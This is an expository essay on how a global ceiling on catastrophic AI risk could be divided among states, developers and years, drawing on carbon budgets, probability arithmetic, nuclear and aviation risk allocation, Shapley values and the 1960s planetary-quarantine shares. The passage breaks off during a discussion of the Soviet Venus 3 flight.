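# Dividing a global limit on catastrophic AI risk among states, developers, systems and years

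## What a catastrophic risk budget is and why it would have to be divided

A catastrophic risk budget is a limit on the total probability of a disaster, treated as a quantity that people can divide, use up and track. For artificial intelligence, governments would agree to keep the chance that AI causes a catastrophe over a stated period below a certain figure. Everyone who builds or runs a powerful AI system adds something to that chance, so governments would also have to settle how much of the limit each country, company and system may use. They have not yet agreed on any such limit. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) found no international legal framework that deals with the danger of human extinction from AI.

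This example and later ones assume a ceiling of 0.1% over 20 years, or one chance in a thousand. The figure was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and is not a recommendation. Suppose the agreement gives one country a fifth of the total, 0.02%. That amount is the country's share, and the country is its holder. If the country has two AI developers, it might pass half of its share to each, giving each 0.01% to cover all its systems for the whole 20 years. When one developer trains a new model, and assessors judge that training and using it carries a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, they subtract that amount from the developer's share as a debit, leaving nine-tenths of the share.

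Engineers already use the term "risk budget" on a smaller scale. *CENTRY* (2026), which describes a method for monitoring the risk of a single AI system, defines it as the sum of three limits, one each for datasets, hardware and models. By this criterion, a system is acceptable if its total risk stays within that sum. A budget divided among countries would have more limits to add up and no central authority to set them.

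A limit on the probability of catastrophe means little until the agreement also fixes how much harm counts as a catastrophe. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank review of laws on advanced AI, US bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. A policy from the developer xAI, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Much of the literature on tolerable AI risk is about human extinction. A limit of 0.1% over 20 years would be very strict for accidents that kill a hundred people, but many would find it far too loose for extinction.

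A ceiling of this kind limits what risk analysts call societal risk, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines as the probability of an event with many fatalities. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person dies. A ceiling also differs from the capability thresholds common in AI policy, which mark abilities that would make a system too dangerous. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* considers risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much, more principled than capability thresholds. Developers' own thresholds remain largely qualitative or tied to capabilities, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes, so they rarely include probabilities that could be added together.

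### Why a limit on each developer does not limit the total

Governments might hope to avoid the dividing altogether by giving every developer the same fixed limit and stopping there. The arithmetic is against them.

Suppose that ten developers each hold their risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% a year. Suppose too that the risks are independent, meaning that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. Each developer then has a 0.999 chance of getting through a year safely. The chance that all ten do so is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.990, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of a catastrophe somewhere. Over 20 years there are 200 such developer-years:

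1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Every developer has kept to its limit, and the world has run an 18% risk.

With twenty developers the figure rises to 33%, and the rule doesn't stop new ones from entering. A company could double its allowance by splitting in two. To keep the combined risk from the original ten within 0.1% over 20 years, each would have to stay at about 0.0005% a year, or one in 200,000, which is two hundred times stricter than the original limit. If an eleventh developer entered, at least one of the ten would have to give up part of its share to make room.

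Current proposals include limits on each company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a regime in which the government restrains companies according to an assessment of the risk each one poses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the project's example figure of a 1% existential risk per company per month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI competition between two countries, Gan (2026) calculates that a hazard of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. The project's example has three companies, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). If all three were at the cap and their risks were independent, their joint risk would be about 30% a year.

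The project itself estimates the total probability of catastrophe at 75% if companies race from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and at about 40% if assessors and a government cap hold each company back. Both figures are judgments made for a worked example, not measurements. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40% would be a great improvement, but 40% is still 400 times the illustrative ceiling. A single company at the 1% cap would use up the world's 20-year allowance in three days.

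Capping one country's companies would not be enough to limit global risk either. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling on the leading country lowers that country's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when a rival that is still racing can catch up at a high level of capability. The model's calibration is illustrative, so the result shows only that this could happen, but it is still a good reason for a ceiling to cover every state with advanced AI.

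### Totals that people have called tolerable

The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in these industries. Nobody has that responsibility for AI worldwide, though economists and engineers have proposed figures.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures on behalf of humanity. In the safe one, humans keep control of the big decisions, AI poses no extinction risk, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the risky one, AI takes over. Humanity then dies out at once with probability p, and otherwise enjoys much faster growth indefinitely. If W₀ is the welfare of the safe future and W₁ the welfare of the fast one when all goes well, the planner is indifferent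 at

p = 1 − W₀/W₁

With growth of 30% a year after the takeover, a discount rate of 3% and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider empirically reasonable, the highest acceptable p is about 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

The acceptable risk depends mostly on the risk-aversion coefficient, which governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1.5, there is an upper limit to how well off anyone can be, however rich, and the safe future already provides 99.7% of the welfare of the fast one, so the planner has little to gain by gambling. At 1, the upper limit disappears and the planner accepts an extinction risk of 45%. At 2, the planner accepts only about 0.001%. The other assumptions matter much less. With the coefficient held at 1.5, every combination of growth and discount rates that Growiec and Prettner tried gives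 a figure between 0.05% and 0.3%. The illustrative 0.1% happens to fall within that range, but choosing a different coefficient could move the ceiling by a factor of tens of thousands, and Growiec and Prettner ask for caution. Their figure also covers only a single gamble on an AI takeover and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Because the model has only one planner, it doesn't address how to divide the risk.

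Engineers tend to start from limits that other industries already work under. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, does so in a comment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). He wants proof that AI companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Over 20 years that comes to one in five million, or 5,000 times less than 0.1%. His limit is stricter than the nuclear targets listed in *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a LessWrong post, where the limits for a large release of radioactivity range from one in 100,000 a year in the United States and Japan to one in ten million in France and Russia. A later version, *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, adds that under US aviation guidance, catastrophic aircraft failures should be rarer than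 one in a billion flight-hours. It also argues that the tolerable risk of human extinction should be considerably lower than that of a skyscraper collapsing.

Nuclear targets apply to one reactor and the aviation limit to one hour of flight, so both limit each holder's risk and have the same weakness as the limit on each developer. The world has roughly 400 power reactors. If each only just met a target of one in 100,000 a year, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 0.4% a year. Societies can tolerate that because a reactor accident leaves most of the world intact. For a catastrophe that could reach everyone, the total risk is what matters. Russell's comment does not make clear whether his figure applies to each company or to all of them together.

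A former ExxonMobil risk engineer compares refinery risk with AI risk in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series in which contributors speak for themselves. The highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from any one source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5–10%. The engineer concedes that the total risk of a whole field is a different thing from the annual risk of one project.

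The post's preferred yardstick is the limit set by Arthur Compton, the physicist who decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere turned out to be higher than three in a million. That limit at least applied to the total risk. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calls it the only documented attempt to set an acceptable limit for that risk, and multiplies it by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 to get about 7,000 expected deaths. The same calculation for a 0.1% chance of extinction today gives around 8 million.

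Expert estimates of the present danger are higher than nearly all of these limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Even when asked to assume that companies and governments had taken cost-effective precautions, they put five of 24 AI risks above a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, and all 24 above 5%. According to the study, many risk-governance frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. If the experts are even roughly right, developers already create far more risk than there would be to divide under a 0.1% ceiling.

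### The carbon budget as a comparison

Countries have argued for decades over how to divide a similar budget for carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and the planet warms almost in proportion to the total that people have ever emitted. That total matters far more than when or where the emissions occur. A temperature goal therefore implies a finite amount that the world can still emit, known as the remaining carbon budget, and each country's emissions leave less for the others. *Entry points for assessing ‘fair shares’ in national mitigation efforts* (Pelz, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) quotes one national climate pledge that put the budget for 1.5°C of warming at 650 billion tonnes, counted from 2010.

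A carbon budget closely resembles a risk budget. In both cases, the country that carries out the activity gets most of the benefit while the harm falls on everyone, and no country can keep the total down alone. The size of the carbon budget also depends on a probability, which is how sure countries want to be of meeting the temperature goal. States did divide an actual probability limit once, in the 1960s, to keep spacecraft from contaminating other planets. But the climate debate has produced a much larger literature on how to divide a budget, including proposals for equal shares per person, shares that reflect past emissions, and grandfathering, which sets shares in proportion to present or past activity.

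That literature mostly records disagreement. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and explains why it considers the pledge fair. Pelz and colleagues cite one country that called its pledge fair because it was consistent with keeping warming well below 2°C, without giving the global total or its own share of it. They recommend that anyone claiming a fair share state the principle, the quantity to be divided, the method of division and the data used. The claimant should also state how much would be left for others, because claims that each look reasonable can easily add up to more than the total.

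One weakness of the comparison with a carbon budget is that no instrument can measure the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. The personal estimates of extinction risk that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01% to above 95%. A government, by contrast, can calculate its carbon emissions from the coal, oil and gas its economy burned, closely enough for others to check.

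Warming builds up gradually, so countries can see when they are exceeding their carbon budgets and tighten their limits, or even try to remove some of the carbon from the air. Catastrophic risk gives no such warning, because a catastrophe happens once or not at all. The ten developers who together ran an 18% risk had an 82% chance of reaching the end of the 20 years without a catastrophe, and they would then have looked exactly like developers who had kept within 0.1%. Assessors would therefore have to estimate each risk and deduct it from a share beforehand.

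### The choices still to be made

Negotiators who agreed on a ceiling of 0.1% over 20 years would still have most of their work to do. They would have to choose whether to divide probability itself or a proxy that is easier to count. Either way, they would need a rule for adding the shares together. They would also have to decide whether a country could use its share at any time in the 20 years or had to stay within a separate limit each year. For the world as a whole, that yearly limit would be about 0.005%.

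Dividing the total among states is likely to cause the most bitter disputes. A country with large AI companies would want shares to reflect present activity. One with a large population and little AI industry would prefer equal shares per person, and might want to sell or save what it did not use. Each government would then have to divide its share among developers and their systems, including developers that do not exist yet.

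Someone would also have to assess how much of the budget each party had used. The AI Futures Project likes the idea of restraining companies by assessed risk but warns that such assessments are subjective, which leaves the scheme open to government malice or incompetence. The problem would be worse between rival governments, because each would have an interest in low estimates for its own companies and high ones for everyone else's. Finally, the agreement would have to specify what happens when a state exceeds its share, or when other states suspect that it has.

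## How separate risks add up to a total

Tonnes of carbon dioxide from different countries add up exactly, so anyone dividing a carbon budget can check the shares by adding them up. Probabilities are harder to combine. Two developers who each run a 0.05% risk of causing a catastrophe might together create a risk of 0.1%, only 0.05%, or well over 0.1%, depending on how one danger affects the other. Negotiators would have to choose a rule for combining risks before they could say how much any share would add to the total.

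If the risks are independent, the total is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that holder i causes a catastrophe, and ∏ is an instruction to multiply together the terms for all the holders. The 18% risk from ten developers came from this formula.

A simpler rule, called the union bound or Boole's inequality, does not assume independence. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The sum can be higher than the total risk, because it counts twice any outcome in which two holders fail together, but it cannot be lower. This holds only if each holder's figure covers every catastrophe it helps to cause, including those it could not have caused alone.

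If five holders share a ceiling of 0.1% equally, the union bound allows each 0.02%. If their risks are independent, each can have 0.020008%, which is larger by one part in 2,500. If a single common cause made either all five fail or none, each could have the full 0.1%.

When risks are this small, negotiators could add up the shares and get almost the same total as with the formula for independent risks. The difference is larger when the risks are large. For the three companies at a cap of 1% a month, the sum is 36% a year, while the formula gives 30%.

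Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, worked out how much of a limit the union bound wastes. They were designing software that plans routes for aircraft and spacecraft while keeping the total chance of failure below a set figure. If one failure rules out all the others, the sum is exact and there is no waste. If failures are independent, the waste is on the order of the limit squared. If N failures always happen together, the waste is (N − 1)/N of the limit, or four-fifths for five holders. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the first case than the last, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually go on to hit another. The waste could be a good deal larger for AI developers who build their systems in similar ways.

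The union bound allows unequal shares. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), a more recent paper on automatic control, requires only that the individual allowances add up to no more than the total. Ono and colleagues explain the advantage of unequal allowances with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Staying equally far from the wall all the way round wastes time. The driver does better to cut close at the corner, where doing so shortens the route, and keep well away on the straight, where driving close to the wall gains nothing.

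*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for a single AI developer, which could allocate more of its risk budget to coding ability, for example, if it expected the greatest benefit there. But the driver and the developer each decide for themselves and gain from the risks they take. When states hold the shares, giving one to the state that can use it most productively also exposes other states to the danger, so efficiency alone can't settle who should get it.

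### Developers that could fail together

AI developers use similar training methods, buy chips from a small number of suppliers and train on much of the same text. A serious flaw in the methods, chips or text could affect several developers at once.

Suppose five developers each have a 0.02% risk, and half of it comes from a flaw in a training method they all use. If the flaw causes a failure at one developer, it causes a failure at all five. The total is then 0.01% for the shared flaw plus five times 0.01% for everything else, or about 0.06%. Negotiators who knew this could raise each developer's share to about 0.033% and stay within a 0.1% ceiling.

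When developers share a weakness, the chance that at least one of them fails is lower, as long as each developer's own risk stays the same. The failures that do occur are likely to be worse, because they happen at the same time.

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate overlaps of this kind because many power stations have two or more reactors. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (Fleming, 2011) revisits a 1983 study of Seabrook, an American station planned with two reactors. The study estimated the frequency of core damage at a single reactor to be 2.3 in 10,000 a year. Doubling that gives 4.6 in 10,000 for the station, but the study's estimate was 4.3, because some accidents would damage both cores and doubling counts those accidents twice.

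The study put the frequency of damage to both cores at 3.2 in 100,000 a year, about 600 times what it would be if the reactors failed independently. Earthquakes accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that frequency. The result surprised the analysts, because the two reactors were to share very little equipment. Fleming advises treating the numbers with caution, partly because the study assumed that an earthquake strong enough to break a component in one reactor would break the same component in the other. The second reactor was never finished, so nobody could update the estimate for a working pair.

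For one type of release, the chance of at least one early death was roughly five times higher with two damaged reactor cores than with one, rather than just double, because twice the radiation would push many people nearby over the dose that kills quickly.

A threshold of harm for AI could have the same effect. If the agreement counted 100 deaths as a catastrophe, two accidents at different developers that killed 60 people apiece would each fall short. If a common cause brought about both at once, 120 people would die. An assessor who looked at each developer alone would find no catastrophe to count against its share of the limit, so the union bound needs figures that include catastrophes a holder helps to cause.

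Interest in accidents involving more than one reactor grew after 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan and three reactors suffered severe core damage. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since studied a site with two nearly identical reactors. Its analysts first searched for anything that could link the reactors, such as a shared electrical switchyard, identical components, connected buildings, common procedures, or an accident spreading from one to the other. They then gave each link a coupling factor, roughly the chance that a failure at one reactor comes with the same failure at the other. Data on such failures are scarce, so the team used generic values of 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1.0 for those involving very large groups of similar components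 and for some kinds of earthquake damage.

The same method would work for two AI developers with a 0.05% risk each. With a coupling factor of 0.2, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.05%, or 0.01%. The chance that at least one fails is then 0.05% + 0.05% − 0.01%, or 0.09%. With a factor of 1.0, the chance that at least one fails is 0.05%.

Cooper and Kuritzky describe their coupling factors as conservative, which is right for their purpose because a high factor gives a high estimate of double accidents. In a risk budget, a low factor would be the conservative choice, because a high one lowers the estimated total and so allows larger shares.

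Simply adding the developers' risks is the better default, because developers would have a reason to exaggerate what they have in common, and wrongly assuming a common cause is a more serious mistake than overlooking one. Suppose five developers divide a ceiling of 0.1% into shares of 0.02%. If their risks all depend completely on one common cause, the true total is 0.02%, and four-fifths of the ceiling goes unused. If negotiators instead grant each developer 0.1% because they wrongly assume a common cause, the true total is about 0.5%, five times the ceiling. A discount for shared methods would also encourage developers to copy one another. Copying can improve safety, and Cooper and Kuritzky report a general belief that common training and procedures do more good than harm, but any such benefit should already appear in a lower risk for each developer.

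### How aviation divided its total

Aviation regulators set their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours by dividing up a larger figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the history.

In the 1960s, the British authority certifying Concorde took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight-hour. It estimated that roughly a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so it gave the systems a total allowance of one in ten million. Checking that all possible failures together stayed within this total turned out to be impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion.

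Dividing an aircraft's total risk limit equally among 100 assumed types of catastrophic failure is an application of the union bound. It lets an engineer check one type of failure without knowing about the other 99, and the combined risk stays within the limit even if some failures coincide. The method fails if the assumed number is too low. An aircraft with 200 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, would have twice the intended risk. A ceiling on AI risk would have the same problem if negotiators set shares for five developers and there were later ten.

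The British authority also recognised that most accidents would have causes outside the aircraft's systems. Negotiators could likewise reserve part of the AI ceiling for dangers that no holder controls. If they reserved 0.02%, the five holders would split the remaining 0.08% equally, getting 0.016% each.

The FAA does not treat one in a billion as a forecast or a target for accident rates, and meeting it is not enough to get an aircraft approved. Under the approach that began with Concorde, no single failure may foreseeably lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

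The union bound holds without independence, but manufacturers also have to look for common causes because they rely on independence when they estimate each individual risk. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, can be controlled with either one, and each fails about once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If one fire could cut both sets of pipes, the systems would fail together far more often. The FAA asks manufacturers to check whether installing equipment close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, or errors in design or maintenance could make several systems fail at once.

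When failures tend to happen together, adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one occurs, while multiplying them understates the chance that all occur. A developer might estimate its risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of three safeguards. If all three relied on the same AI model, the true risk could be many times higher than the estimate, and correctly adding that estimate to everyone else's would not fix the error.

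### Risks that belong to no single holder

Some dangers arise only when the actions of several parties combine. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that no developer can deal alone with system-level harms such as cascades of disinformation, and criticises existing safety policies for looking at one type of hazard at a time. One of his examples is a cyberattack whose effects spread until research laboratories can no longer follow their biosafety procedures. If one company's system carried out the attack and the laboratories depended on another company's system to run those procedures, either system might have been harmless without the other.

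If criminals could steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it, that risk must count against the developer's share, because the developer would have helped to cause the harm, even if unintentionally. The criminals hold no share, so the risk would otherwise be missing from the total, and the union bound requires every risk to be included. If the thief were another state's intelligence service, the same risk would count against both states' shares. Counting it twice would err on the safe side and give both states a reason to prevent it.

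Racing affects the risk estimates. A developer that cuts its testing short because a rival is close behind poses a higher risk than it would without competition. Assessors would have to account for rivals when judging each holder's risk. In Gan's model, an assessor who looked only at the restrained leader would record an improvement while the global risk rose.

Negotiators could put risks that arise from interactions between holders in a common reserve or assign them to the holders involved. *CENTRY* allows for both options within a single AI system. Its basic method spreads any risk from interactions among data, hardware and models over those three components, without assuming that they are independent. Users can instead add separate terms for the interactions. Among states, a reserve would be easier to agree on because no state would have to accept blame, but states would also have little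 reason to keep it small. Assigning the risk gives holders that reason, provided they can agree on how much of it each is responsible for.

### Dividing a joint risk between two holders

Suppose there are only two holders, A and B, and no risk if neither operates. The ceiling is 0.1%, and each has a share of 0.05%.

In one case, A and B would each create a risk of 0.04% alone, but together they create 0.12% because their systems interact. An assessor might measure each holder's stand-alone risk, meaning the risk it would create if the other did not exist. Both holders would then be under their shares, and the sum would be 0.08%, so nobody would notice that the true total was over the ceiling.

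In the other case, their risks overlap. A and B would each create a risk of 0.10% alone, but together they create only 0.12%, because most of the danger comes from a flaw they share. Stand-alone risks would now reveal the problem, but an assessor might instead measure marginal risk, the probability that one holder adds given what the other is already doing. Adding A to B raises the total from 0.10% to 0.12%, so A's marginal risk is 0.02%, as is B's. These add up to 0.04%, and the breach again goes unnoticed. A government that wanted to avoid a limit could therefore quote its marginal risk truthfully.

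Using both measures would not settle the matter, because each overstates the total in the case where the other understates it.

| | Compounding risks | Overlapping risks |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| B alone | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| A and B together | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Sum of stand-alone risks | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| Sum of marginal risks | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.12% | 0.12% |

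The holders' Shapley values always add up to the true total risk. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. If the holders arrive one at a time, a holder's Shapley value is the risk it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

Two holders can come in only two orders. When the risks compound, A adds 0.04% if it comes first and 0.08% if second, an average of 0.06%. When they overlap, A adds 0.10% if it comes first and 0.02% if second, which also averages 0.06%. B's figures are the same. In both cases each holder exceeds its share by 0.01%, and together these excesses equal the 0.02% by which the total exceeds the ceiling.

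For n holders, let v(S) be the total risk when only the holders in a group S operate. The Shapley value of holder i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of holders in S and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i, including the empty one. The last bracket is what i adds to the group. The fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

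If five developers each had a 0.1% risk from the same shared cause, each would have a Shapley value of 0.02%. In any order of adding the developers, the first adds the whole 0.1% and the rest add nothing, and each developer comes first in a fifth of the orders. Each developer's marginal risk would be zero, because shutting down any one of them would not change the total.

The drawback of Shapley values is that they require many more estimates. Assessors need one estimate per holder for stand-alone risks, but Shapley values require one for every possible group of holders, which means 31 for five holders, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Almost all of these estimates concern hypothetical worlds in which some of the developers never started work, so nobody could check them against experience. If holders interacted only in pairs, assessors would need only 15 estimates for five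 holders and 55 for ten. Each holder's share would then be its stand-alone risk plus half the effect of every pair it belonged to, with overlaps counting as reductions. Even that would require rival developers, perhaps in rival countries, to reveal enough about their systems for someone to judge how they might interact.

Holders would have reasons to object even if they trusted the estimates. When risks compound, A is assigned 0.06%, although its systems alone would create only 0.04%. If A had been operating for years before B arrived, it could argue that B added the extra risk and should be assigned all of it. The Shapley value does not depend on who actually came first.

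The Shapley value also ignores fault. Suppose a developer's model would be harmless in its own hands but creates a 0.04% risk once another state steals it. Neither party could create that risk alone, so the Shapley value assigns 0.02% each to the thief and the victim. A holder's debit can also change without any action by the holder. If four of the five developers whose risk has a common cause shut down, the fifth's debit would rise from 0.02% to 0.1%, although its systems had not changed and total risk had not increased.

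A cruder rule would debit each holder for all the risk it helps to cause and keep the sum of the debits within the ceiling. Assessors would then need one estimate per holder, based on the world as it is. A and B would each have a debit of 0.08% when their risks compound and 0.10% when they overlap, so the rule would detect the breach in both cases because the debits add up to more than 0.1%. To get down to 0.05% each, A and B would have to cut their risks further than the ceiling requires. If every risk shrank in proportion, the true total would fall to 0.075% in the compounding case and 0.06% in the overlapping one, and the rest of the 0.1% would go unused.

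## Planetary quarantine: a probability ceiling that was divided among states

When space agencies began planning flights to Mars and Venus, biologists worried that spacecraft would carry living microbes there. If the microbes multiplied, they might wipe out native life before anyone had studied it, or scientists might mistake them for native life. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, responded by limiting the probability that the world's spacecraft together would contaminate a planet. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union each a fixed share of that probability and left the rest to everyone else.

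In 1959 NASA issued the first American rule, which ordered its engineers to sterilise anything that might hit another world. The rule set no probability limit and, taken strictly, meant removing or killing every microbe on board. According to *When Biospheres Collide*, NASA's history of the subject, the agency soon found this prohibitively difficult, because treatment harsh enough to kill everything could also wreck the equipment. By 1962 a NASA conference had settled on the more modest goal that no more than one landing in 10,000 should carry a living microbe.

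### Three dates for one limit

COSPAR's limit was 1 in 1,000 for each planet, but sources give different dates for it. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* gives 1964, and Harrison and North's *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (1973) gives 1966. The US National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* gives 1969 and quotes enough of COSPAR's wording to settle the date.

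The 1964 resolution set risk limits for individual spacecraft. A craft meant to land had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism. An unsterilised craft meant to orbit or fly past could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

The scientists behind the resolution had a broader aim. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) recall in *Contamination of Mars* that the analysis was based on a 0.999 probability of carrying out many biological experiments before contaminating Mars, which leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000. At a study group meeting in Florence, each member present gave his best estimate of every unknown quantity, and the group used these estimates to derive a limit for one craft. The Soviet member was ill and missed the discussion. Hall, who became NASA's planetary quarantine officer, was also a member, which may be why he dates the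 overall limit to 1964.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 was an aim in 1964. In May 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended it as an explicit limit for each planet and asked all spacefaring states to adopt it. NASA did so in September 1967. COSPAR agreed to it in 1969 for a "period of biological exploration" ending in 1988. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* also quotes the 1969 text.

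The limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to each craft, whereas the later limit of 1 in 1,000 applied to all countries' craft together. Tennen treats the move between them as a tenfold change in a single limit. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, write that the standard allowed for as many as 60 missions. If 60 landers had each just met the 1964 limit, the chance that at least one carried a microbe would have been about 0.6%. The chance of contamination would have been lower, because the microbe also had to escape and multiply, but the resolution set no limit on that total.

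The Academies give the period as 1968 to 1988, so COSPAR's limit happens to match the illustrative AI ceiling, except that COSPAR's applied to each planet separately.

### The national shares

NASA's history lists the parts into which COSPAR divided the limit.

| Holder | Share for each planet |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.044% |
| Soviet Union | 0.044% |
| All other countries together | 0.012% |
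| Total | 0.1% |

The list gives no reason for the split. The two rivals' equal shares look more like a political settlement than the result of a formula, since a formula based on population or planned flights would probably not have made them exactly equal. The two countries had about an eighth of the world's people and received 88% of the budget. The remaining 12% was reserved for newcomers, with no rule for dividing it among them.

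The shares add up to exactly 0.1%, so the division followed the union bound. COSPAR left each country to distribute its share among its own missions.

### From a national share to a single flight

In the United States this was the job of the planetary quarantine officer. To check a mission against its limit, NASA used a formula that a COSPAR working committee had developed in London in 1967. Hall gives it as

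P(c) = Σ Nᵢ · P(st) · P(uv) · P(sa) · P(r) · P(g)

P(c) is the probability that the mission contaminates the planet, and Nᵢ is the number of living microbes at launch in one source, such as the outer surface or the inside of a component. The next three terms are the chances that a microbe survives the stresses of the journey, the ultraviolet light in space, and entry into the planet's atmosphere, respectively. P(r) is the chance that it then gets out of the spacecraft alive, and P(g) is the chance that it grows and spreads. The sum runs over all the sources.

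The terms before P(g) give the average number of living microbes that the craft releases. In 1970 the US Space Science Board recommended a P(g) of 1 in 10,000 for Mars. A mission with a contamination limit of 1 in 10,000 could therefore release an average of one living microbe. If P(g) were a million times smaller, the same mission could release an average of one million.

To set the limits, the officer had to forecast how many flights capable of contaminating the planet were still to come, and of what kind, and then divide the US share among them. If he expected 10 equally risky American flights to Mars, each could have a limit of 0.0044%, but if he expected 40, the limit fell to 0.0011%. In an early analysis, Sagan and Coleman assumed 60 landers and 30 orbiters or flybys for the whole world. NASA assumed 70 landers and 30 flybys in its 1966 proposal to COSPAR. The United States launched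 eight spacecraft to Mars by 1975 and then none until 1992. Overestimating the number of flights makes the limits needlessly strict, while underestimating it lets early flights use up the share before the last ones leave.

The officer could correct the forecast over time. A consulting firm, Exotech, kept a running account of the probability that past flights had contaminated each planet and projected the probability for future flights. The two Viking missions to Mars each started with a limit of 7.2 in 100,000. After several successful Mariner flights, the officer raised their combined limit to 20 in 100,000, nearly half the US share for Mars.

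Hall's table gives the limits for individual missions:

| Mission | Planet | Limit per flight, in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mariner 1 and 2 | Venus | 10 |
| Mariner 3 and 4 | Mars | 4.5 |
| Mariner 5 | Venus | 3* |
| Mariner 6 and 7 | Mars | 3* |
| Mariner 8 and 9 | Mars | 7.1* |
| Pioneer 10 | Jupiter | 6.4* |
| Mariner 10 | Venus | 7* |
| Viking 1 and 2 | Mars | 10 |

Several exponents are illegible in NASA's scan of the table, so the figures with an asterisk assume 10⁻⁵. With 10⁻⁴, Mariner 8 alone would have more than the entire US share for Mars, and with 10⁻⁶, these limits would be far stricter than those for earlier and later flights.

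On this reading, the limits for the eight Mars flights add up to 49.2 in 100,000, more than the US share of 44. NASA did not necessarily exceed its share, because the officer could reassign any unused allowance. Mariner 3 and Mariner 8 failed soon after launch and never reached Mars, and a flight that went well used less than its limit. Adding up the limits a country had issued would therefore have overstated how much of its share it had used.

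Hall explains that the method favoured orbiters and flybys over landers. A craft not meant to touch the planet could often meet its limit through reliable guidance, without expensive sterilisation. Before the increase, each Viking flight had a limit hardly higher than the Mariner 8 orbiter's, even though it included a lander as well as an orbiter.

This probably added little work for the landers, because they needed sterilising anyway. According to NASA's history, not knowing whether a lander held 100,000 microbes or a billion left the length of the heat treatment uncertain by more than 20 hours, or at least five hours for each factor of ten. At five hours, halving a lander's limit would have meant about an hour and a half of extra heating. An orbiter with too small a share might have needed sterilising when it otherwise would not have. Equal cuts can therefore impose very unequal burdens,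 which negotiators would also have to consider when setting shares for AI developers.

### Whether one Soviet flight used up the budget for Venus

On 16 November 1965 the Soviet Union launched Venus 3 to deliver a capsule to the surface of Venus. The landing failed, and the spacecraft reportedly hit the planet. Soviet officials said afterwards that they had sterilised the capsule, but they gave no figures, and some Western observers doubted the claim. If Venus was already contaminated, further precautions seemed to have little point.

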